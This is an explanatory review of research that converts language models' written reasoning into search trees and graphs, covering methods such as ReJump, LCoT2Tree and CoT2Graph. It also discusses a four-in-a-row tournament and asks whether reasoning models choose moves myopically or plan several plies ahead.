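# Search trees in the written reasoning of language models, and whether the models plan ahead

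## Search trees, planning depth and written reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long working text before it gives its answer. In a board game or a puzzle, this text tends to read like search. The model names a move, the reply it expects, and its own answer to that reply, then later goes back and tries a different move. Researchers have begun to convert such texts into search trees, diagrams that game programmers and psychologists use to describe planning. They want to know whether the move a model plays depends on the deeper parts of the tree or only on the next position. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did this for four-in-a-row and concluded that the models' moves depend only on the next position.

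A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, so text written before the answer can affect the answer. This text is usually called a "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace". It can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train models to write a trace before the answer. They give the model a problem, let it generate a trace and an answer, check the answer with a program, and adjust the model so that sequences ending in right answers become more likely. Typically nothing in this procedure checks the trace, so training reinforces even a trace with wrong or irrelevant steps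 if the answer is right. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore prefer the term "derivational trace" to "reasoning trace". The more common term, "reasoning trace", is harmless if it only names the text before the answer and leaves open what that text does.

### From a trace to a tree

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the whole conversion. Number the squares 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom. The opponent plays crosses and holds two opposite corners, 1 and 9. The model plays noughts, holds the centre, 5, and has the move. An invented trace might run like this:

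> I have the centre, they have 1 and 9. What about the corner, 3? That threatens 7, so they have to play 7. But then they threaten both 4 and 8. If I block 4, they play 8, and if I block 8, they play 4, so I lose either way. What about the edge, 2? That threatens 8. If they play 7 instead of blocking, I win at 8. So they block at 8, which threatens 7, and I take 7. That looks fine.

The tree it implies, with O for the model's moves and X for the opponent's:

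```
present position (O to move)
├─ O3
│   └─ X7
│       ├─ O4 ── X8    crosses win
│       └─ O8 ── X4    crosses win
└─ O2
    ├─ X7 ── O8        noughts win
    └─ X8 ── O7        game goes on
```

The current position is the *root*. Each move in the diagram marks a *node*, the position that results from that move. A *ply* is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. A node's *depth* is its distance from the root in plies. The nodes at depth 1, here O3 and O2, are the *candidate moves* that the model considers for its next turn. *Breadth* is the number of candidate moves, here two, and excludes the replies the trace lists further down. The depth of the tree is the depth of its deepest node, here four plies. A *leaf* is a node where the written line of moves stops.

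Choosing a move from a search tree requires scoring the positions in it. A quick way is to use a *heuristic value*, a score computed from visible features of a position without looking further ahead. For noughts and crosses, one can count the lines that contain none of the opponent's marks, then subtract the opponent's count of such lines. After O3, noughts have three such lines and crosses have two, so the position scores +1. After O2, each side has three, so the position scores 0 and the corner move, O3, looks better.

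It is a blunder, as the trace spells out, and *minimax backup* is the procedure that turns the spelled-out lines into a verdict. It scores the leaves and passes the scores up the tree on the assumption that each player picks the best move for itself. Say a win for noughts is worth +10 and a loss −10. Under O3, noughts get to choose between two blocks, and both lose:

V(O3) = max(−10, −10) = −10.

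Under O2 the opponent chooses. X7 hands noughts a win, while X8 followed by O7 leaves a position that the line count scores at +1 (two open lines against one). The opponent takes whichever is worse for noughts:

V(O2) = min(+10, +1) = +1.

The order of the two candidates has flipped.

### Myopic choice

A *myopic* model of choice scores only the position immediately after each candidate move and picks the move with the highest score. With the line-counting rule, it picks O3 and loses, even if the trace contains the refutation of O3. A *full-tree* model of choice scores the leaves, backs the scores up the tree, and picks O2, which draws against good play.

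"Myopic" describes how a player chooses its moves, not how well it plays. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a player with a table of the true outcome of each one could look a single ply ahead, ignore everything deeper, and never lose. A player who backs up values through eight plies of lines containing illegal moves will play badly. How well a one-ply player does depends on how good its scores are, so a language model found to choose myopically could still win most of its games.

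### Three senses of looking ahead

People use "how far ahead does the model look" for at least three different quantities.

*Written depth* is how many plies ahead the trace spells out. A careful reader can count them from the text.

*Effective depth* is how many plies ahead the content still influences the choice. Reading the reasoning alone cannot establish this, because it depends on whether the model would have played something else if the deeper lines had been different or absent.

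*Latent horizon* is how far ahead the model's hidden states carry information about what it will write or answer. Hidden states are the internal arrays of numbers that the network computes at each token. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines them with probes, small predictors that use a hidden state to estimate the coming tokens, the length of the trace and the final answer. Latent horizon is naturally measured in tokens or steps of text, and a ply of the game need not correspond to any fixed number of them.

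Suppose the model writes the whole trace above and then plays O3 anyway. Its written depth is four. If an experimenter deletes everything except the naming of the two candidates and the model still plays O3, here and in similar positions, its effective depth is one. If a probe can also read "3" from the hidden states at the first word of the trace, before either candidate appears in the text, the latent horizon covers the entire trace, even though the model chose the move without looking ahead in the game.

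The opposite combination is just as possible. A model whose move follows from the written lines could have an effective depth of four and a very short latent horizon, because its internal state does not determine the move until the last line of analysis is written. Xu and colleagues report a similar result for a task that asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. Their probes could decode the answer only around the final count, and without a reasoning trace the models performed close to chance.

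They call this a "myopic horizon", but Chen and colleagues use "myopic" in a different sense. A short latent horizon on such a task suggests that the model relies on its written steps to reach the answer, whereas myopic choice in Chen and colleagues' sense means that the deeper written steps do not drive the model's choice.

### The dispute over whether language models can plan

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, held that autoregressive models, which generate each token from the text before it, cannot plan by themselves. They argued this partly from results and partly from the principle that such a model spends the same time on every token, whereas some problems need far more work than others. Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. The work needed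 to answer it has no upper limit, but the model's one-word reply takes as long as any other one-word reply.

On average, only about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 generated ran without error and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard block-restacking exercise, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems from a plain description with no worked example. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names without changing the logic, it solved none of the 600. Such renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, so the researchers concluded that the models were retrieving approximate plans from memory.

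The argument from principle weakens once a model writes a trace. Each token still takes constant time, but the model can write more tokens for a harder problem and so use more computation on it. A footnote in the 2024 paper addresses this objection by stating that step-by-step prompts or training change "the nature of the original prompt/training". That seems right, and it means the argument largely doesn't apply to reasoning models, which are defined by their changed training.

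Those who think the models can plan point to later results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, an early reasoning model. On a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, and it ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. Chen and colleagues, summarising this side, also cite strategic games.

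Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) test planning most directly in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since revised to include newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best conventional planner, limited to one processor core and 30 minutes per task, solved 234. When they replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. GPT-3.5, run on the same tasks, solved none. These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot produce valid long plans.

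The sceptics have changed their position accordingly. Kambhampati and colleagues now consider it beyond dispute that writing intermediate tokens improves performance, but they question whether the trace leads to the answer in any logical sense.

Scores cannot settle that question. In the noughts-and-crosses position, the correct move O2 could come from backing values up the tree, from a remembered rule (against opposite corners, play an edge), or from a one-ply heuristic that happens to favour edges, and all three earn the same mark. A wrong move is no more informative, since a model that searches properly on a misread board loses the same point as one that does not search.

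The planning results are all ambiguous in this way. Corrêa and colleagues observe that in Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch. That recipe always works, and it produces valid plans hundreds of steps long without comparing any alternatives. Gemini's advantage over the best conventional planner was largest in Childsnack, a domain of repetitive action patterns, where it solved 44 of 45 tasks and the planner solved 23. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game in which one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 tasks and the planner solved 22. These results are roughly what one would expect from a system with good recipes and moderate search, though other explanations would fit too.

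Gemini may also have relied on memory, since it often recognised Sokoban and three other domains despite the random strings. But recall of familiar domains cannot be the whole explanation either, because in the four domains it never recognised, it lost only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved before renaming.

### Why the best-known models are mostly missing

Identifying which procedure a model uses requires looking beyond its answers, most obviously at its reasoning trace, but outsiders cannot read the raw traces of most proprietary models. OpenAI provides a summary instead of the raw reasoning tokens for the models it hosts, and Google returns "thought summaries" for Gemini. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for Claude, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and many recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return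 no thinking text unless the developer requests it.

Companies have given various reasons for not showing users a model's full chain of thought. In 2024 OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the chain of thought usable for monitoring. It did not want to train the chain of thought to comply with policy, because that could make it unreliable as evidence, and it did not want to show users an untrained one. Its later developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason, and Anthropic cites preventing misuse.

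A summary of a reasoning trace is nearly useless for research on search trees. "Considered the corner and the edge, chose the edge" is a fair summary of the invented trace above. It preserves the breadth of two but reduces the written depth from four plies to one, so any depth measured from it would depend on what the summariser left out. Researchers outside the company also cannot delete passages from the full trace, because they don't have it, and they cannot probe hidden states without the model's weights.

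Corrêa and colleagues write that Gemini exposes its reasoning tokens, and they base their remarks about recognised domains on those tokens. According to Google, however, the interface returns only a summary of the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues could analyze only the 14 of their 27 tournament entrants that had complete traces. This excluded GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The 14 are mostly Chinese models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM), plus one Llama model and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B at two effort settings. Developers can see GPT-OSS's unedited trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the company's hosted models will not offer this for now. Applying a result about these 14 entrants to the strongest proprietary models therefore means extrapolating to other companies' training methods and to later generations of models.

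## Extracting trees from written reasoning

A trace about a board game refers to specific squares, and the rules of the game determine whose turn comes next, so converting it into a tree takes more patience than judgement. A trace about a physics problem has no squares or turns, so researchers must first decide what counts as a node. Chen and colleagues worked with board-game traces, which are easier to convert, but some features of their trees still come from the extraction rules rather than the text.

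### The four-in-a-row tournament

The board has four rows and nine columns. White moves first, and the players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom. The first to get four in a line, in any direction, wins. A full board without such a line is a draw. Chen and colleagues chose this game over chess or Go because language models have probably seen much less of it in training, and because psychologists already had a tested model of how people play it.

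On each turn the model received the rules and the position, written as a line of text such as `1WBB5/2BW1W3/1W1BW4/9`. Slashes separate the rows, W and B stand for white and black pieces, and a digit gives the number of empty squares in a run. The first row has one empty square, a white piece, two black pieces and five empty squares. Rows and columns count from zero, so the white piece in that row is at (0,1). The model could reason at any length and then had to answer with a row and a column.

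Twenty-seven entrants played in the tournament, and every pair met four times, for a total of 1,404 games. The 14 entrants with complete traces played in 1,092 of them, 364 against each other and 728 against the other 13. Those games produced 9,696 traces.

### From trace to nested list

The extractor is itself a language model, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. It receives a player's trace and answer and returns a nested list of moves. Chen and colleagues give this example:

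```
[[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]]
```

Each pair of inner brackets holds one move, followed by the replies to it. As a tree, the list looks like this:

```
present position (model to move)
├─ (2,4)
│   ├─ (1,3)    opponent's reply
│   └─ (2,2)    opponent's reply
└─ (0,3)
```

The player considered two candidate moves. It wrote out two possible replies to (2,4) and none to (0,3). The breadth and the written depth are both two.

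The extraction prompt is several pages long, and people wrote only the first version. Chen and colleagues then revised it automatically using DSPy, a framework for tuning prompts, with an optimizer called GEPA. GEPA proposes new wordings, tests each on traces that a person has already annotated, and keeps the one that produces the most accurate trees.

Under the final prompt, GPT-5 is to record a move only if the trace gives its coordinates. "Block on the left side" adds no node to the tree, and "the other end" of a line adds one only if the same branch has already named both ends. A candidate move counts even if it is mentioned only briefly or rejected immediately.

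The two sides always alternate, with the model's moves at depths 1, 3 and so on, and the opponent's at depths 2, 4 and so on. GPT-5 places each reply only in the branch where it appears in the trace. If the model writes that (2,4) forces the opponent to play (1,3) and then turns to (0,3), GPT-5 does not copy (1,3) under (0,3), even if it would be just as sensible there. If the model returns to (2,4) later in the trace, GPT-5 adds any new replies to the existing node.

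These rules decide cases that careful readers could decide differently, and some of these decisions affect the depth of the tree. One example in the prompt is "I could fill (2,1),(2,2),(2,3)". A human player would probably read this as a plan for three successive turns, but under the prompt it becomes three alternative moves for the next turn. Because the tree must alternate strictly between players and the phrase includes no opposing moves, there is little other choice. Some lookahead, though a crude kind that ignores the opponent, is therefore recorded as breadth. In another example, the opponent's vertical line needs three more squares, and GPT-5 records them as three alternative replies rather than three moves in sequence. Chen and colleagues don't count such sentences, so it is hard to say how much they flatten the trees.

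The extraction request also contains only the player's text, with no separate copy of the position. If the player misreads the board and considers a move to an occupied square, GPT-5 has no instruction to leave it out. This is the right choice for recording what the player wrote, but it means the tree can contain illegal lines of play.

### Agreement with a human annotator

To test the extractor, Chen and colleagues drew ten traces from each of the 14 entrants, 140 in all, and kept them out of the prompt tuning. An annotator read each trace and wrote out its tree by hand. They then compared each pair of trees with a similarity score:

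Sim(T, T′) = 1 − TED(T, T′) / max(|T|, |T′|)

TED is the *tree edit distance*, the smallest number of edits, such as inserting or deleting a node, needed to turn one tree into the other. |T| is the number of nodes in T. Identical trees score 1. Chen and colleagues used a version of the distance that ignores the order of siblings, because the order in which a trace lists its candidates has no meaning for the tree.

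Suppose the annotator drew the small tree above, which has four nodes without the root. If GPT-5 overlooks the reply (2,2), one insertion repairs the tree:

Sim = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

If GPT-5 finds all four moves but hangs (2,2) under (0,3), the repair takes a deletion and an insertion:

Sim = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Both faulty trees still have the correct breadth and maximum depth, so an extractor can do very well on those two quantities while making more mistakes in the tree as a whole.

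Across the 140 traces, the average similarity was 0.956. GPT-5 matched the annotator's maximum depth in 98.6% of traces, the breadth in 87.9%, and the entire tree in 75.0%. Where the trees differed, the median difference was one node. The larger disagreements were in the longest traces, which had 40 to 60 nodes.

| Depth | Recall (share of the annotator's nodes that GPT-5 found) | Precision (share of GPT-5's nodes that the annotator also had) |
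|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| 2 | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| 4 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

GPT-5's extraction gets less accurate with depth, but it adds wrong nodes about as often as it misses right ones. At depth 3 and beyond, it recorded 158 nodes and the annotator recorded 164. These counts show that GPT-5 isn't simply dropping deep nodes, which would make every player look short-sighted.

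The test also included few deep nodes. Of the annotator's 1,150 nodes, 800 were candidate moves at depth 1, so the score of 0.956 mostly measures agreement about candidates. Recall at depth 4 was calculated from some of those 164 nodes, which were spread over 140 traces.

Chen and colleagues use the trees to test whether a full-tree or a myopic model of choice better predicts the players' moves. The remaining extraction errors put the full-tree model at a disadvantage but barely affect the myopic one. The myopic model uses only the depth-1 nodes, which GPT-5 gets almost entirely right. The full-tree model also uses the deep nodes, and GPT-5 misses about one in six of those at depth 4. Under minimax, one wrong leaf can reverse the ranking of two candidates. The effect is probably modest because three trees in four are exactly right, though it will be larger in the longest traces.

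The validation set has only one human tree per trace, so it is unclear whether two people would agree with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with the annotator. The annotator probably followed the same conventions as the prompt, in which case the agreement also can't show whether those conventions are good. For example, if the annotator and GPT-5 both flatten a plan into three candidates, that counts as a success.

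### Why searching for coordinates is not enough

Coordinates appear in only three formats in these traces, so a simple parser can find them more cheaply than a language model can. Chen and colleagues also wrote such a parser, and it found 97% of the moves the annotator had marked, the same share as GPT-5.

The parser also extracted coordinates that were not moves under consideration, which make up about two thirds of the coordinates in a typical trace. It extracted 18.1 coordinates per trace, while the annotator marked 6.3 moves. (The annotator's trees have about eight nodes per trace, so the 6.3 presumably counts a square once even if it appears at several nodes.) Players usually go over the board before they consider any move, with sentences such as "White has a piece at (1,3)". Such a sentence has the same format as a considered move and differs only in meaning.

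The parser also returns a flat list, which doesn't record whether (1,3) was a candidate, a reply to (2,4) or a reply to something else, so the list can't be used to determine depth.

### ReJump: partial solutions and jumps

In mathematics, where there are no positions to serve as nodes, *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses partial solutions instead. The root is the state before the solver has worked anything out, and an edge means that one partial solution builds directly on another. A second layer records the order in which the trace visits the nodes. Each transition is a "jump", labelled as calculation, verification or backtracking.

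One of their two main tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. For example, a trace for 3, 11, 11 and 12, a problem they use, might make three attempts. It first adds the elevens, subtracts 3 and adds 12, which gives 31. It then goes back to the sum of the elevens and adds 12/3, which gives 26. Finally, it starts over by dividing 11 by 11 and finds a solution.

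```
start
├─ 11+11
│   ├─ (11+11)−3
│   │   └─ (11+11)−3+12 = 31
│   └─ 11+11 and 12/3
│       └─ (11+11)+12/3 = 26
└─ 11/11
    └─ 3−(11/11)
        └─ (3−11/11)×12 = 24
```

Zeng and colleagues compute six metrics from such a tree and its jumps. For this invented trace they come out as follows:

| Metric | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Solution count | number of leaves, including dead ends | 3 |
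| Jump distance | average number of edges between one attempted solution and the next | (4 + 6)/2 = 5 |
| Success rate | share of attempted solutions that are correct | 1/3 |
| Verification rate | share of transitions that check earlier work | 0 |
| Overthinking rate | share of attempts that come after the first correct one | 0 |
| Forgetting rate | share of traces in a set that recalculate a solution they had already reached | this trace does not count |

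A large jump distance means the solver moves between very different approaches, and a small one means it varies the last step or two.

Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the tree first and the jumps in a second pass, with a separate prompt for each kind of task. The prompt for mathematics changes what an edge means, because it has Gemini start a new branch only where the reasoning model abandons one approach for another, and put all the steps of one attempt in a single chain, even steps that do not depend on each other. An edge within an attempt may therefore mean only that one step came after another.

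Zeng and colleagues validated the extractor in two ways. For the Game of 24, they built 82 reference structures of 4 to 20 nodes, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a trace to fit each one, and corrected the traces by hand. They then used the extractor to recover the structures from the traces. It reached a tree similarity of .943 and a jump similarity of .940, where jump similarity compares how often each type of transition follows each other type. Chen and colleagues later borrowed the tree similarity formula, but here it compares only shapes, so a tree with the right branches would score 1 even if the arithmetic in every node were wrong.

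This test is easier than it looks, because the same model wrote the traces and parsed them, and it wrote them to fit a tree. Real traces digress more. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, human inspectors approved 81% of the extractions from DeepSeek-R1's real traces and 80% of those from QwQ-32B's. With three extractions per trace, at least one was acceptable for 90% and 94% of traces, respectively, but this only helps if someone is available to pick out an acceptable one. Inspectors who see a finished tree may also approve choices they would not have made themselves.

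A classifier given the six structural metrics predicted whether a trace's final answer was right with 92% accuracy on MATH-500 and 80% on the Game of 24. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 69% and 68%, respectively. The MATH-500 result is less impressive than it sounds because 85% of the classifier's feature importance came from success rate, the share of attempted solutions that are correct. If a trace's only attempt is correct, the final answer will nearly always be correct too.

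Jump distance also mattered in the Game of 24, and it can be computed without knowing the correct answer. Zeng and colleagues had two models answer each problem three times and picked the answer from the trace with the largest jump distance. Compared with a majority vote, this raised accuracy from 0.76 to 0.82 for QwQ-32B and from 0.77 to 0.84 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. In the same game, reasoning models beat the ordinary models they came from by making more attempts and varying them more, though each attempt was about as likely to succeed as one by the ordinary model.

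### LCoT2Tree: thoughts on numbered levels

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LCoT2Tree, a more general extractor that works for mathematics, science questions and code. DeepSeek-V3 first condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of its main steps. The program cuts the trace into "thoughts" at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and DeepSeek-V3 assigns each thought to one or more steps of the sketch. DeepSeek-V3 also labels each thought's relation to the previous one as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.

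The program then builds the tree by a fixed rule. If a thought belongs to a later step than the latest node, it becomes that node's child. Otherwise, the program goes back to the most recent node one step before the thought and starts a new branch there. For example, if the latest node is at step 3 and the next thought covers steps 1 to 3, the program returns to the root and attaches a new chain of three nodes.

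Each node is a piece of text, and its depth is a step number in a summary. The rule assigns each node's parent because traces often omit which earlier step they return to. If a trace resumes an older branch instead of the latest one, the rule attaches the thought in the wrong place. The missing information also matters when researchers train models on known searches.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the trees help predict if a response is correct. They collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong responses from each of five reasoning models on each of four benchmarks. They then trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, to classify the responses from their trees. Averaged over the benchmarks, it classified 71% to 77% of responses correctly, depending on the model, compared with 67% to 72% for a baseline that used only response length. The gain reached 15 percentage points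 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but stayed below two points on the coding benchmark. Traces that split into too many branches were more often wrong.

### From trees to graphs

Every node in a tree has one parent. That suits a game, in which each position follows from the one before it, but a step in a deduction often combines two or more earlier results. Several groups have therefore used directed graphs instead, in which a node can have several parents. The edges usually run only from earlier text to later text, so no path returns to its starting point.

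*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed scheme. Each node is a clause, sentence or short passage and belongs to one of eight classes, including planning, fact, assumption, restatement and reflection. Each edge has one of 14 labels, such as the one for a link from a premise to its conclusion. Behaviours appear as small patterns in the graph. For example, a verification can be found by searching for a plan to check an earlier statement, followed by a node that supports or refutes that statement.

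The scheme has no automatic extractor. The researchers annotated 30 traces themselves, with an average of 44 nodes each, and did not report agreement between annotators or any prediction of correctness. Their annotations do give a sense of how much a tree of attempts leaves out. Only 41% of the edges ran from a premise to a conclusion, and many of the rest concerned plans and the model's assessment of its own earlier steps.

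*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents CoT2Graph, which automates a simpler analysis. A program splits the trace at words such as "Therefore" and "However". A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, then labels every pair of steps by whether the later one depends on the earlier one. If it does, the model also labels the relation (inference, background knowledge, observation, reflection on the reasoning, or repetition) and rates its strength from 0 to 10. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps, so a trace with 44 steps has 946 pairs. The program merges steps that repeat each other, which can create loops in the graph.

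A human check of 95 edges found 85.3% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82, which is good but comes from a small sample. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, predictions of correctness based on the graphs were right for 65% to 71% of traces from three small reasoning models. Predictions from LCoT2Tree were right for 63% to 68% of the same traces, and predictions from length alone were right for 58% to 66%.

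Banfi and colleagues also examined which parts of the graph their predictor relied on. For correct traces, it relied mostly on the first fifth or quarter, where the model broke the problem down. For incorrect traces, it gave more weight to steps in the middle that combine many earlier lines of reasoning. They caution that this explains the predictor's behavior, not the language model's, and doesn't show that those steps cause the errors.

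However, the graphs were nearly useless for locating false steps. A version of the network trained to flag such steps recognised only about 8% of those that contained an outright error. The shape of a graph can show that a step is redundant, but not that its arithmetic is wrong.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using logic puzzles on grids, where a program can check the content. A node is a single claim, such as "The cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and an edge leads from a premise to what follows from it, or from a claim to its restatement. GPT-5.2 extracts the claims with the help of pattern matching, and GPT-5-mini finds the premises. The puzzle software then tests each claim against the rules and the solution, except for claims about half-finished boards.

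Repeated extractions from the same trace produced sets of claims that overlapped by 79% to 98%, depending on which model had written the trace. The extracted edges were less reliable. In a manual check of 200 edges, 151 (75.5%) were fully correct, and most of the faulty ones lacked a premise.

From the graph they computed an efficiency score:

η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|)

|V| is the number of claims in the graph, and C* is the set of claims needed to state the solution. To get H, they spread one unit of "logical mass" evenly over the claims from which the argument starts, let it flow along the edges, and measure its dispersion as an entropy. Suppose a graph has 64 claims and the solution needs 8. With logarithms to base 2, an even spread over all 64 claims gives H = 6 and η = 0. A spread over just 8 claims gives H = 3 and η = 1.

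Berdoz and colleagues tested the score, η, on Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees. Across 85 solved instances, η did not correlate with the length of the trace, but it had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of true claims. In a smaller comparison, η averaged 0.055 for ten failed traces and 0.127 for 35 successful ones. The number of claims tracked accuracy better than η did, with a correlation of −0.67, which they attribute to harder puzzles producing both bigger graphs and more errors. The size of η also depends heavily on whether the claims that state the solution are counted. In their stability tests, it averaged 0.82 to 0.95 for the three source models with those claims and about 0.15 without them.

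| Extractor | Node | Edge | Human check | What the structure predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | position after a considered move | a move | 140 hand-drawn trees: similarity 0.956, 75.0% exact | the player's move (not answer correctness) |
| Zeng and colleagues, ReJump | partial solution | builds on, or comes after in the same attempt | .943 on 82 constructed traces; 80–81% approved on MATH-500 | correctness: 92% on MATH-500, 80% on Game of 24 |
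| Jiang and colleagues, LCoT2Tree | piece of text at a numbered step | move to a deeper step | judged by prediction instead | correctness: 71–77% |
| Lee and colleagues, ReasoningFlow | clause or passage with a role | one of 14 relations | people did all the annotation | no prediction |
| Banfi and colleagues, CoT2Graph | step, with repeats merged | typed dependency with a strength | 95 edges: 85.3% agreement | correctness: 65–71% on GPQA |
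| Berdoz and colleagues | single claim | premise to conclusion, or restatement | 200 edges: 75.5% fully correct | share of true claims: correlation 0.37 with η |

The percentages in the last column come from different questions, models and mixes of right and wrong answers, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The only direct comparison is on GPQA, where CoT2Graph scored about two points higher than LCoT2Tree.

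### Does structure make answers better?

Models tend to branch more and fail more on hard questions. A classifier can therefore predict wrong answers from the amount of branching even if the branching doesn't cause them. This problem affects most of the correctness predictions in the table.

Choosing among several answers to the same question is a better test because it holds the question constant. The gains from jump distance in the Game of 24 came from this kind of test. Banfi and colleagues ran another, in which a 7-billion-parameter model answered 600 MMLU-Pro questions five times each. An answer picked at random was right 43.2% of the time, and the answer whose graph looked most promising was right 54.5% of the time. The best method without a graph scored 2.9 points lower than the graph method, a gap of about 17 questions. A graph's shape seems to carry some information about quality,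 but not much more than other methods provide.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, report larger effects. They converted traces into graphs by having a language model select each step's parents from a shortlist of earlier steps. Another model compared pairs of traces for efficiency and coherence, and they trained a scoring model on 103,000 of these comparisons. All the traces in the training pairs had correct answers, so the scoring model could not learn to rank traces just by spotting wrong answers. Using its score to select answers produced gains of up to 19.3%, and using it as a reward in training produced gains of up to 3.9%. But the comparisons used summaries and the text of the steps as well as the graph, so the gains can't be attributed to structure alone.

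### What "recovered" can mean

In all the human checks, a person either draws a tree from the same text the extractor used or reviews a finished tree or edge. An extractor that passes has recovered what a careful person would find in the trace. Berdoz and colleagues describe their goal as extracting "the latent reasoning structure underlying the textual trace", but their tests can't establish that they have done this. The puzzle software can confirm that a claim is true, but not that the model relied on it to reach the solution.

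A reader cannot determine a trace's effective depth from the text alone, or from a tree extracted from it. Suppose one player chooses its move using the lines it has written, and another settles on a move first and then writes the same text. GPT-5 would return the same tree for both, and the annotator would agree with it both times. If a player considers a move without writing it down, that move would be missing from both GPT-5's tree and the annotator's, so the omission would not lower recall.

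Even if the structure of an extracted tree predicts correct answers, that doesn't show that the model uses this structure to reach them. A well-organised trace may help the model reach a better answer, or the same underlying ability may produce both the organised trace and the correct answer.

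## Depth and breadth of the extracted trees, compared with human players

Most of the four-in-a-row trees are wide and shallow. For each entrant, Chen and colleagues averaged each turn's maximum tree depth over all turns. The averages range from 1.00 ply, meaning the entrant almost never wrote out an opponent's reply, to 3.48 plies. The mean across the 14 entrants is 1.78 plies, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

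Candidate moves are the most common nodes for every entrant. The opponent's replies are less common, and for most entrants the numbers drop quickly after that. The 140 trees that the annotator drew by hand contain 800 candidate moves, 186 replies and 164 deeper nodes, or about 5.7, 1.3 and 1.2 per trace. Each reply belongs to one candidate, so at least 614 of the 800 candidates (about 77%) have nothing below them. In those cases the entrant named the move, perhaps commented on the position, and went on to something else.

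Players with quite different search habits can have nearly the same average maximum depth. A player that writes one-ply trees on three turns out of four and a four-ply tree on the fourth averages 1.75 plies. Another player gets nearly the same average by stopping after the opponent's first reply on most turns. The first player may be looking further ahead only when the position requires it. If the opponent has three in a line and the fourth square is open, for example, the only sensible options are to win at once or to block, so there is little to calculate. Chen and colleagues report the average number of nodes at each depth, which doesn't distinguish the two habits.

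### Tree size and win rate

Entrants with larger trees won more of their games. This was true across all 14 and also within families such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. To find out whether depth or breadth was responsible, Chen and colleagues fitted a linear regression:

win rate = constant + β₁ × depth + β₂ × breadth

| Measure | β | p |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | −0.015 | 0.82 |
| Breadth | 0.075 | 0.0025 |

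If breadth and depth are measured in raw units, considering one more candidate move per turn is associated with a win rate 7.5 percentage points higher at the same depth, while searching one ply deeper at the same breadth is associated with almost no change. Chen and colleagues conclude that the entrants that search more have an advantage mainly because they consider more candidates.

The result for breadth is fairly strong for such a small sample, but the result for depth is close to uninformative. With 14 entrants, the depth coefficient of −0.015 and its p-value of 0.82 imply a standard error of about 0.064 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.16 to +0.13. The upper end of that interval is well above the estimate for breadth, so the data are compatible with an extra ply having no effect, and also with it having a larger effect than an extra candidate.

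The interval is so wide partly because entrants that write deeper trees also tend to write broader ones. A regression can separate the effects of depth and breadth only by using entrants whose trees are deep but narrow, or broad but shallow.

The 14 entrants are also not fully independent. Four are DeepSeek models, three are Qwen, two are GLM and two are Kimi, and GPT-OSS-120B appears twice with identical weights. The last is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which produced fewer than 20 usable trees. Chen and colleagues therefore leave it out of their later analyses, but they seem to count it as a full data point here.

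The extraction rules may also lead the regression to attribute some of the effect of depth to breadth, because they record some planned sequences of moves as alternative candidates. If stronger entrants write more of these sequences, part of the apparent effect of breadth is crude lookahead.

Chen and colleagues also found that entrants with a higher ratio of breadth to depth won more often. This adds little, because the ratio is calculated from the same breadth and depth figures for the same 14 entrants.

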